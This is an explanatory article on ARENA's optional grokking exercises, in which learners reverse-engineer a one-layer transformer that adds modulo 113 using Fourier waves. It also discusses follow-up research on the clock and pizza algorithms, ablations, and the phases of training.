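# ARENA's grokking and modular arithmetic exercises: reverse-engineering a Fourier algorithm

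## The exercises, the task and the trained network

In the grokking and modular arithmetic programming exercises, learners reverse-engineer a small neural network that adds two numbers modulo 113. The exercises are in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that uses the numbers inside a trained network to work out what algorithm it runs. They are based on research that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researchers trained such a network, worked out from its weights that it adds by rotating around a circle, and used that knowledge to analyze its training. The network also shows grokking, meaning that it suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

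ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Its materials are also free online, where Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counted twelve exercise sets in the interpretability chapter alone. The grokking set is an optional one. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, took it up as an optional track after working through most of the course with a group at the Recurse Center, and found it a step up in difficulty. In its call for applicants to the ninth run, in October and November 2026, ARENA still put grokking among the topics that participants may choose after the core exercises, though the topic does not appear in the list for interpretability week in ARENA's report on the eighth run. An anonymous study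 guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *Capstone*, gives the set's number as 1.5.2 (as of July 2026) and lists three parts:

- periodicity and the Fourier basis, meaning the constant, sine and cosine waves that together can rebuild any list of 113 values exactly;
- circuit and feature analysis, a circuit being a group of weights that jointly does one job;
- analysis during training.

Balcells's notebook, dated 2 April 2024, borrows heavily from ARENA's materials, so it shows in detail what the exercises were like then. ARENA may have revised them since.

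### The task

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus P. With P = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Clocks work the same way with a modulus of 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In the exercises, the inputs a and b each run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and 113 possible answers.

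The network starts with no information about the order of the numbers. Each number is input as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that number, so 50 is no closer to 51 than to 7. The network therefore has to treat addition as classification, picking one of 113 labels for each pair of symbols. It is trained on some of the cells in a 113 × 113 table and has to learn to fill in the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the first paper to train networks on such tables to study generalisation, compares the task to solving a Sudoku.

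### From "a b =" to an answer

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with only one layer. Its input is always three tokens: a, b and "=", in that order. It produces an output at each position, but only the output at "=" counts as its answer.

The first step is the embedding. A matrix called W_E holds a list of 128 numbers for every token, where 128 is the network's width. The network looks up the list for each of its three input tokens and adds another learned list that marks the token's position.

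Attention comes next, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. The "=" token is the same in every sum, so its position has no information about a or b until attention moves it there. Each of the layer's four attention heads gives the three positions weights that sum to one, then adds a mixture of information from the three tokens, in those proportions, to the list at "=". Nanda and colleagues found that in the trained network, "=" gives itself an average weight of only 0.1% to 0.4%. Balcells's plots show the rest splitting evenly, on average, between a and b, which makes sense because the order of the inputs does not affect the result.

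The list at "=" then enters the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One more matrix, W_out, converts the 512 results back into a list of 128 numbers, and the unembedding matrix W_U converts that list into logits, the scores of the 113 candidate answers c. The highest score wins. If x stands for the list at "=" after attention, the last stretch reads:

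neurons = ReLU(W_in x + b_in)

logits = W_U (W_out · neurons + x)

The "+ x" in the second formula carries the output of attention past the neurons and directly to the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed this connection, the network's accuracy did not change. The later analysis therefore treats the logits as approximately W_U W_out times the neuron activations, so a single matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns describes how each neuron affects the logit for each answer.

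The network also lacks LayerNorm, a rescaling step found in most transformers. According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Neel Nanda's write-up of the work before it became a paper, this leaves only three non-linear operations: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the multiplication of those weights by the vectors they apply to, and the ReLU. Everything else is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so anything more the network does must happen in one of these three operations.

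### Training and the grokking curve

The network is large for its task. The dimensions above imply about 227,000 adjustable weights, while Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or roughly 3,830 sums, so it has ample room to store every training answer separately. The other 70% formed the test set, which they used only to measure performance on unseen sums.

Training reduces the loss. The softmax function converts the 113 logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss on an addition problem is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln(113), about 4.7. A loss of one millionth means the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.999999.

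Each training step computes the loss on all the training pairs, and the optimiser, a standard algorithm called AdamW, then slightly adjusts every weight to lower it. One step is therefore one epoch, a complete pass through the training data. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, was 0.001, and the run lasted 40,000 epochs.

AdamW also applies weight decay, shrinking each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. Nanda and colleagues set the decay to 1, which Balcells describes as very high. This shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve in about 700 steps. Weights stay large only if gradient updates keep offsetting the decay, and when two solutions fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights.

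In Balcells's plot of such a run, the training loss falls below one millionth in just over 1,000 epochs. The test loss meanwhile stays where it began or rises slightly, the usual sign that a network has memorised its examples. Nothing visible changes for thousands of epochs. Then, shortly before epoch 10,000, the test loss begins to drop steeply, and by about epoch 14,000 it too is below one millionth. Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern in all five runs they started from different random weights.

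Power and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, discovered this behaviour and named it grokking. In their most dramatic example, they trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

The curve is puzzling because the training loss seems to leave nothing more to learn. Most practitioners would see overfitting and stop the run. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda offers an explanation that he labels fairly speculative. A general method for addition needs several parts that work together, and each part is of little use without the others, so early in training the loss gives only a weak gradient towards any of them. Memorising needs no such coordination, so it happens first.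 Once the network has memorised the training answers, the gradients that lower the loss and those that shrink the weights nearly balance, but the network can still improve by producing the same answers with smaller weights. Treating a + b and b + a as the same sum, for example, halves the amount it has to store. On this account, the network keeps moving towards the general method while its test loss stays high, because a network that still relies partly on memorisation performs badly on sums outside the training set.

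The delay in generalising appears only with the right amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues found that with plenty of data, the training and test losses fall together. With very little, the network only memorises. Near the lower limit, the delay is very sensitive to the size of the training set. On a task of combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table, reducing it by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

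The role of weight decay is less settled than the exercises might suggest. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks do not grok on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. Yet Power and colleagues produced their division curve without weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. They used a deeper network and up to a million training steps, and most of their experiments used small batches, whose randomness they found also helps generalisation. Weight decay was still among the most effective aids they tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most other interventions. It seems to be necessary for this training recipe and to speed up grokking considerably elsewhere, but it is probably not necessary for grokking in general.

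### What learners receive and what they write

Learners repeat the paper's analysis without training the network themselves. Balcells's notebook downloads one file containing the loss history of a finished run and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved every 100 epochs. For most of the work it loads checkpoint 400, which at that spacing is from epoch 40,000, the length of the run in the paper. Only the third part uses the earlier checkpoints.

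The exercises also use TransformerLens, a software library that lets users read, store, edit, remove or replace a model's activations, the values it computes between input and output. A single command runs the model and returns every activation together with the logits. Balcells runs it on all 12,769 sums at once, so a learner can check a claim about a neuron against every possible input. Few other networks allow this. With a language model, for example, researchers can only test a sample of the possible inputs.

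The learners' own programming falls mainly in the first two parts. Judging by the code in Balcells's notebook, it includes:

- multiplying weight matrices together to see how an input token affects a given neuron;
- decomposing weights and activations into waves;
- finding the wave frequency to which each neuron responds most strongly;
- deleting everything except a chosen set of waves and measuring the loss again.

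Balcells notes that the third part had far fewer exercises and a lot of ready-made code, most of which he attributes to Nanda, for computing and plotting quantities across the checkpoints. The learner mostly runs this code and interprets the curves.

The downloaded network is almost certainly the one in the paper. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network relies on five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where k is the number of complete cycles a wave makes between 0 and 113. Balcells's code finds the same five. Nanda and colleagues also found that a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons. In the notebook, the corresponding groups contain 44, 93, 145, 87 and 64 neurons, which also total 433, and the paper likewise reports 44 neurons at k = 14. A chance match is very unlikely, because 56 distinct frequencies allow about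 3.8 million sets of five, and when Nanda and colleagues retrained the network from four other random starting points, each run produced a different set of only three or four.

A learner who reaches 433 has therefore confirmed that the published analysis is right about the published network, using the same weights and, in places, the original author's code. This is more a check on the reasoning than an independent replication. Evidence that other networks add in the same way has to come from the retrained runs.

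## Evidence from weights and activations: how the network adds on a circle

Running the model on all 12,769 sums gives a learner 12,769 values for every neuron and every attention weight. The learner then rearranges each list into a 113 × 113 grid, with one row for each a and one column for each b, and plots the grid as a heatmap. Balcells found this the most interesting leap in the exercises, and hard to grasp.

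The heatmaps are periodic. Nanda and colleagues found that the first neuron's activation repeats with frequency 42, and the first attention head's weight on *a* repeats with frequency 35. The embedding matrix is periodic too, which the learner can see by plotting one of its 128 dimensions across all 113 numbers. This periodicity is surprising because the network must have learned the order of the numbers from the training answers alone.

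### The Fourier basis

A pattern with 42 cycles along each side is hard to read by eye, so learners rewrite it in the Fourier basis. For a list of P values, the basis consists of the waves

1/√P, √(2/P) · cos(w_k x) and √(2/P) · sin(w_k x), for k = 1, 2, …, 56,

where w_k = 2πk/P and x is the position in the list. That makes 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 waves for 113 values, enough to rebuild any list exactly. Higher frequencies would add nothing, since a cosine with 113 − k cycles passes through the same 113 points as one with k cycles.

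Multiplying a list by a wave entry by entry and adding up the products gives the wave's coefficient, which measures how much of that wave the list contains. The square roots in the formulas scale the waves so that the squares of the 113 coefficients add up to the sum of the squares of the original values. If the constant is left out, a frequency's share of the total squared coefficients equals the share of the list's variance that it explains.

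Multiplying every wave in a by every wave in b gives a two-dimensional basis for the grid. There are 113 × 113 such products, again as many as the grid has cells.

Changing to the Fourier basis loses no information and makes the structure easy to see. A single embedding dimension looks jagged when plotted across all 113 numbers, but its Fourier transform is close to zero except for a few spikes. Nanda and colleagues found only six non-negligible frequencies in the whole embedding matrix, and the later layers make significant use of just five, called the key frequencies. In the logits, only 20 of the 12,769 two-dimensional Fourier components are significant, four for each key frequency.

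### Nine terms and five groups of neurons

For any one frequency k, nine terms of the two-dimensional basis matter:

- the constant;
- four linear terms: the cosine and sine of w_k a, and the cosine and sine of w_k b;
- four products: cos(w_k a)cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a)sin(w_k b), which pair like with like, plus cos(w_k a)sin(w_k b) and sin(w_k a)cos(w_k b), which pair a cosine with a sine.

Balcells's code uses these coefficients to give each neuron a frequency. It subtracts the neuron's average activation, which removes the constant term. It then squares and adds the remaining coefficients at each frequency, picks the frequency with the largest total, and divides that total by the sum over all frequencies to get a score. The denominator leaves out products that mix two frequencies, such as cos(w_14 a)cos(w_35 b), so the score is slightly too high. This seems to matter little, because in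 Balcells's plots each group's average coefficients are concentrated at the group's own frequency.

This procedure sorts 433 of the 512 neurons into the five groups. By this measure, each group's key frequency explains between 93% and 100% of the variance of every neuron in the group. The other 79 neurons respond to the same frequencies less cleanly and seem to be active on every input, which would make them act linearly.

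*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why a neuron settles on one frequency. In the simpler two-layer network it analyses, frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the winner tends to be the one that starts out large, with its input and output waves already well aligned. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training a single neuron on modular addition does not always lead to a single frequency.

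### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

The four products are the clue to the algorithm, because they are the terms in the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. It has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b into cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), for each key frequency. Each pair of values gives a point on a circle.
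2. Attention and the MLP combine these into waves of the sum:
 cos(w_k(a+b)), which equals cos(w_k a)cos(w_k b) minus sin(w_k a)sin(w_k b), and
 sin(w_k(a+b)), which equals sin(w_k a)cos(w_k b) plus cos(w_k a)sin(w_k b).
3. The output weights compare the sum with every candidate answer c:
 cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))sin(w_k c)
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five key frequencies.

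The network doesn't have to multiply activations in the third step, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each c and can be stored in the weights.

Learners who check the algebra may run into two misprints. In the paper's version of the first identity, the second factor is cos(w_k a) but should be cos(w_k b). Balcells's notebook has a sign error in the cosine formula, which carries into the last identity and makes its right-hand side cos(w_k(a+b+c)). Taken literally, that would make 100 + 50 equal 76 instead of 37 (mod 113), because 37 + 76 = 113.

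At frequency 14, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. They add up to 210.3 degrees, the same angle as 37, which is the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The remainder needs no separate calculation, because adding 113 to a number adds 14 full turns and leads back to the same point.

The score for 37 is therefore cos(0) = 1. But 45 lies only 3.2 degrees from 37 on this circle, since eight steps of 14/113 fall just short of a full turn. Its score is 0.998, almost a tie. The other frequencies break it, as these scores show, with all five frequencies weighted equally:

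| Frequency k | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Every frequency gives the correct answer its maximum score, while a wrong answer scores high at some frequencies and low at others. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, each 16 away from the correct answer, 37, and their totals are barely half as large. The scores depend only on the distance between c and the correct answer, so the gap is the same for all 12,769 sums. The real network weights the five cosines unequally, which changes these totals, but each cosine still peaks at the correct answer.

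### How closely the weights match

Periodic patterns alone would not show that the network combines its waves in this way. Nanda and colleagues tested this on W_L, the matrix that maps neurons to logits. According to the algorithm, each column should consist only of cosines and sines of c at the key frequencies:

W_L ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k c) · u_k + sin(w_k c) · v_k]

Here u_k and v_k are lists of 512 numbers, one for each neuron. Five frequencies with two lists each make ten directions, so the matrix should have a rank of about 10, while the maximum for a matrix with 113 rows is 113. The part the formula misses has a norm, or overall size, under 0.55% of the whole matrix's norm.

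The lists u_k and v_k also show which combinations of neurons the output depends on. Under the algorithm, weighting the neurons by u_k should give a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)). For k = 14, the two largest terms in the result are 44.6 cos(w_14 a)cos(w_14 b) and −43.6 sin(w_14 a)sin(w_14 b).

In the exact identity, the two coefficients would have the same size. The single term 44.1 cos(w_14(a+b)) explains 93.2% of the variance in the whole result, which is the lowest share among the ten directions; the highest is 98.2%.

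The logits provide a third check. Nanda and colleagues fitted all 113 × 113 × 113 of them (about 1.44 million) with a weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The fit has only five adjustable weights and explains 95% of the variance.

These measurements establish what enters the neurons and what the output uses from them, but they reveal little about how the neurons turn one into the other.

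### How ReLU neurons multiply

The second step of the algorithm multiplies a wave of a by a wave of b, and a neuron can only add its inputs and cut off negative totals. Attention does some of the multiplying. Each head's weight on a is approximately

0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)),

with a single frequency k per head, and the head multiplies this weight by the information it moves. In two of the four heads, that information consists almost entirely of waves at the same frequency, so the output contains products of the two inputs. But these heads work at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and move nearly identical information, so their variations cancel out and they only make the waves larger. The products at 14, 41 and 42 therefore have to come from the ReLU.

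The exercises explain this with an approximation:

ReLU(A + B cos(w_k a) + B cos(w_k b)) ≈ α + β cos(w_k a) + β cos(w_k b) + γ cos(w_k a)cos(w_k b)

The argument is that a parabola roughly follows the bend in ReLU, and squaring a sum produces a product, as in (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². Balcells reports that the materials describe this argument as "handwavey" and that he accepted it as a small leap of faith. The argument shows that a product can appear, but not why the other terms don't disrupt the result or how large the error is.

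Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out a fuller explanation by looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. They studied one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, with attention fixed so that the network simply averages a and b. Each neuron then has a phase φ, a shift of its wave along the circle, and its input is proportional to

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) = 2 cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ).

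The sum a + b has already appeared, but with half the angle the network needs. ReLU doubles that angle through the absolute value in its formula, (x + |x|)/2. The absolute value of a cosine repeats twice as often as the cosine because the cosine's negative half flips up into a second hump.

Doubling alone would leave every neuron with its own shift. Yip and colleagues found that the weight from a neuron to answer c follows cos(w_k c + 2φ), with an output phase almost exactly twice the input phase. They also found the phases spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then close to calculating an integral:

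∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle under the curve, as in the schoolbook method for estimating an area. The sum is inexact because the number of neurons is limited, but the error in their main model was only 3% to 5%. They also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights, without running every input. This limit was 48% to 70%, much higher than the measured error, which they attribute to an incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. Of 151 retrained models, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies always matched. In those 100 models, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies.

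To test the role of the absolute value, he and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still answered every sum correctly with |x| or x², but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The functions that work all contain a part that gives the same output for x and −x, and in ReLU that part is |x|/2.

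The success of x² also puts the exercises' parabola on firmer ground. For a squaring neuron, the contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) · [cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + 2cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets is useful. The other two depend on φ and cancel when the network sums the outputs of neurons with evenly spread phases. A single neuron therefore multiplies poorly, and the informal argument in the exercises is hard to follow partly because it covers only one neuron.

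### Clocks and pizzas

The factor cos(w_k(a−b)/2) does not appear in the Fourier multiplication algorithm, where the score depends only on a + b and c. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this factor indicates a different algorithm, which it calls the pizza. It calls Nanda and colleagues' method the clock, because that method adds two angles as the hand of a clock does.

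A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network has to determine which pair of opposite slices the midpoint lies in. The logits at one frequency are

clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

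The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the score is almost zero for every c. At frequency 14, this happens when a and b are 4 apart, and the factor is 0.01. Other frequencies can compensate, since the factor for the same pair is 0.73 at frequency 35 and 0.88 at frequency 52.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks modulo 59 with constant attention and with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75%. With three circles, that network reached 91.4% accuracy and the ordinary-attention network reached 100%. When they mixed the two designs, networks changed sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed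 a larger share to change. By this classification, the ARENA network should be a clock because it uses ordinary attention. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had embeddings that met the paper's strict test for circularity, and some of the others formed lines or more complicated curves.

Later work has made the distinction less clear. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the full logits of their supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explained 86%. The clock formula fit better because each neuron had a weak second wave, usually at twice its main frequency, which adds to the correct answer's score just when a and b are nearly opposite. A pizza network can therefore produce clock-like logits, so the 95% fit in the ARENA network does not prove that the network adds angles before its neurons.

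Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the neurons' inputs instead. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza models and plotted the values just before the ReLU for the neurons of one frequency. A clock model should produce a circle, and a pizza model should produce a filled disc. Both models produced the disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

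### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one more general method. The Chinese Remainder Theorem states that if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders from dividing by those numbers identify the answer. For example, when the modulus is 91 = 7 × 13, an answer that leaves 3 when divided by 7 must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the answer is 10, the only number below 91 in both lists.

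Since 113 is prime, it does not split up like this. McCracken and colleagues replace exact remainder classes with approximate ones, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45, followed by 21 and 53, the wrong answers that scored well in the worked example. At frequency 35, its nearest neighbours are 79 and 108. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different group, and the correct answer is the number that all the groups share.

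McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear gap between the correct answer and all others grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of producing a gap of a tenth of the maximum score. That fits the three to five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found in their five runs. In trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

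The neuron-level evidence for this unification is strong. In all the one-layer designs, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency closely fits the input to most neurons. Whether the networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail an algorithm must specify. The template requires only a few frequencies and neurons that respond to different groups of neighbouring numbers. It doesn't specify how the network calculates those responses. Zhong and colleagues studied that calculation, so their clock and pizza algorithms could differ and still both fit the template.

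It is still unclear how much of the ARENA network's multiplication happens in attention and how much in the ReLU. A learner could apply Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' test to one group of neurons at a time. The two multiplying heads work at frequencies 35 and 52, so any departure from the disc should appear in the neurons at those frequencies. The neurons at 14, 41 and 42 should show the ordinary pizza algorithm.

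## Evidence from ablations and training checkpoints

The periodic patterns show which waves the network contains, but not whether it uses them. For example, the embedding matrix has a sixth sizeable frequency that the later layers barely use. Even though five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits, the remaining 5% could still determine which answer gets the highest logit.

In an ablation, learners remove or replace part of the network's computation and measure the loss again to test whether the network uses that part. If the network runs the Fourier multiplication algorithm, removing the key waves should ruin its answers, and removing everything else should do little harm.

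### Removing waves from the finished network

Balcells measures the loss on all 12,769 sums, which is 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ for the intact network. His first ablation reduces each of the 433 neurons in the five frequency groups to the nine Fourier terms at its own frequency and leaves the other 79 neurons unchanged. This lowers the loss slightly, to 1.87 × 10⁻⁷. Also removing those 79 neurons raises it to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, so they help, but the network performs almost as well without them.

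A stricter ablation deletes everything from the logits except the constant term and the terms cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. The loss falls to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, about 190 times lower than before.

Balcells also removed one group of neurons at a time:

| Frequency of the removed group | Neurons in the group | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 0.0002 |
| 35 | 93 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 145 | 0.0019 |
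| 42 | 87 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 64 | 0.0244 |

Each removal multiplies the loss by roughly a thousand or more, but the network remains accurate. A wrong answer has a loss of at least ln(2), about 0.69, so with an average loss of 0.024, at most 3.5% of answers can be wrong. A group's size doesn't predict its importance, since the group at frequency 52 matters so much despite being the second smallest. In the worked example of 100 + 50, 52 is the only key frequency that gives the wrong answer 53 a negative score, which may explain its importance. With equal weights, removing it narrows the gap between the scores of the correct answer, 37, and 53 from 2.41 to 0.76.

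Nanda and colleagues ran similar tests, but measured the loss on unseen sums, where the intact network has a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with fitted combinations of waves at a single frequency raised the loss by 3%. Keeping only the trig terms in the neurons lowered the loss by 77%. By Balcells's measurements, these terms account for only 10% to 20% of the variance in the neurons' activity, so most of that activity does not help the network produce the answer.

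The paper's clearest test uses the ten directions u_k and v_k, the combinations of neurons that the output weights convert into logits. Projecting the activations onto these ten directions, which discards the other 502, halves the loss to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the ten instead raises the loss to 5.27. Uniform guessing would give 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without these directions. The four retrained networks show the same pattern. Removing their key frequencies from the logits produces losses between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies cuts the loss to less than a third of its original value.

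### Why removing information can help

When the network is nearly certain of an answer, its loss on that sum is approximately

Σ exp(−gap_c), summed over all wrong answers c,

where gap_c is the correct answer's logit minus the logit for c. Suppose that stray waves widen a gap by 2 on half of the sums and narrow it by 2 on the rest. Where the gap widens, the loss shrinks to 0.14 of its former size, and where it narrows, the loss grows 7.4-fold. The average grows 3.8-fold. Noise that averages out to zero in the logits therefore still raises the loss, and deleting it helps. The intact network already answers every sum correctly, so the gain is only in confidence.

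Part of the 190-fold improvement also follows from arithmetic alone. Keeping only waves of a + b means averaging the logits over all pairs with the same correct answer, then discarding 51 of the 56 frequencies. The averaging cannot raise any network's loss, because the loss is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of the averaged logits never exceeds the average of the original losses. The evidence for the algorithm is that removing the 51 frequencies does no harm and removing the key frequencies damages performance.

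### Restricted and excluded loss

The same ablations work on the checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues turned them into two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly and move before the visible jump in performance. They calculate the restricted loss of a checkpoint as follows:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 sums, which gives a 113 × 113 grid of logits for each answer c.
2. Rewrite each grid in the two-dimensional Fourier basis.
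3. Set every coefficient to zero except the constant and the 20 products that make up the trig terms, four for each key frequency.
4. Turn the coefficients back into logits and compute the loss.

The result shows how well the checkpoint would do using only the general method. The exercises use a slightly stricter version, called "trig loss", which keeps only the two combinations of products that form cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)).

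Excluded loss reverses the third step by deleting the key-frequency terms and keeping everything else, and it is measured only on the training pairs. A memorised table of answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so deleting a few barely affects it, but the general method stops working without them. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network increasingly depends on the general method, even for sums it has already memorised.

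The paper's main version deletes all five key frequencies together. The exercises delete one at a time and plot a curve for each, showing when the network comes to depend on it. Balcells writes that these curves cover the whole dataset, but his code uses the training pairs, as the paper does.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases:

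| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Total squared weight | reaches about 3.5 times its final value | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

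During memorization, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss because the network stores answers without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the network gradually switches to the Fourier algorithm for the training sums. The change doesn't show in the training loss, since both methods answer those sums correctly, but it does show in the weights. Balcells found that the total squared weight was about 3.5 times larger after memorization, at around epoch 1,000, than after grokking. Weight decay favours the Fourier algorithm because it fits the same training sums with much smaller weights.

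The test score jumps only in cleanup because the two methods both add to the same logits. Both raise the correct answer's score on a training sum, but on an unseen sum only the general method reliably does so, and the leftovers of memorization add arbitrary scores to other answers that can outweigh it. Restricted loss falls early because it is computed without these leftovers, which the test loss includes. In Balcells's plots, the test loss is 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the trig loss during the jump, and about 230 times as large afterwards.

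Once the general method handles the training sums, the stored answers hardly reduce the loss further. Their gradients can no longer offset weight decay, so they shrink. Nanda and colleagues track this with the Gini coefficient, which here measures how unequally the weights are distributed over the frequencies. It rises sharply during cleanup as a few frequencies come to dominate.

Balcells's comparison of trig losses is weak evidence for his conclusion that only the general solution uses the trig terms. He finds the same trig loss on the training pairs as on all pairs, but waves of a + b give identical logits to every pair with the same sum, whether or not the pair is in the training set. The two losses would therefore be nearly equal whatever the network had learned. The early fall in excluded loss is better evidence, because it shows the network fitting its training data without the key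 frequencies.

Other parts of the network also change long before the jump. Two of the five key frequencies are visible as small peaks in the embedding by epoch 200, and all five are visible by epoch 7,000. The "=" token stops attending to itself within 100 epochs, but it attends equally to a and b only from about epoch 9,000. The logits come to depend on the trig terms earlier than the neurons do. Balcells reports Nanda's conjecture that circuits form backwards, because output weights can extract something useful even from random neurons, while neurons get almost no training signal through random output weights.

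Balcells takes the gradual changes as evidence against the idea that the network finds the general method by wandering at random, and a steady rise in excluded loss over 8,000 epochs does fit poorly with that idea. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that grokking merely sharpens an algorithm already in place. It studied plain ReLU networks trained with so many wrong labels that they reached only 0.40% accuracy, extracted the phases of the waves in their weights, and used them to build idealised networks that reached 95.8%. But the researchers also gave the idealised networks clean waves and the right way of combining them, so the original networks were probably further from the algorithm than that figure suggests.

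### What weight decay contributes

When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit did not form at all. Stronger decay brought grokking forward and weaker decay delayed it. (The epoch counts that the paper prints beside this finding run the other way, apparently by mistake.)

Whether and when the networks generalised also depended on the modulus. Networks trained on addition modulo 53 never generalised with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising a table of 53 × 53 sums takes so little weight that only strong decay favours the general method. Networks trained modulo 401, where the 30% of the table used for training is about 48,000 sums, generalised immediately.

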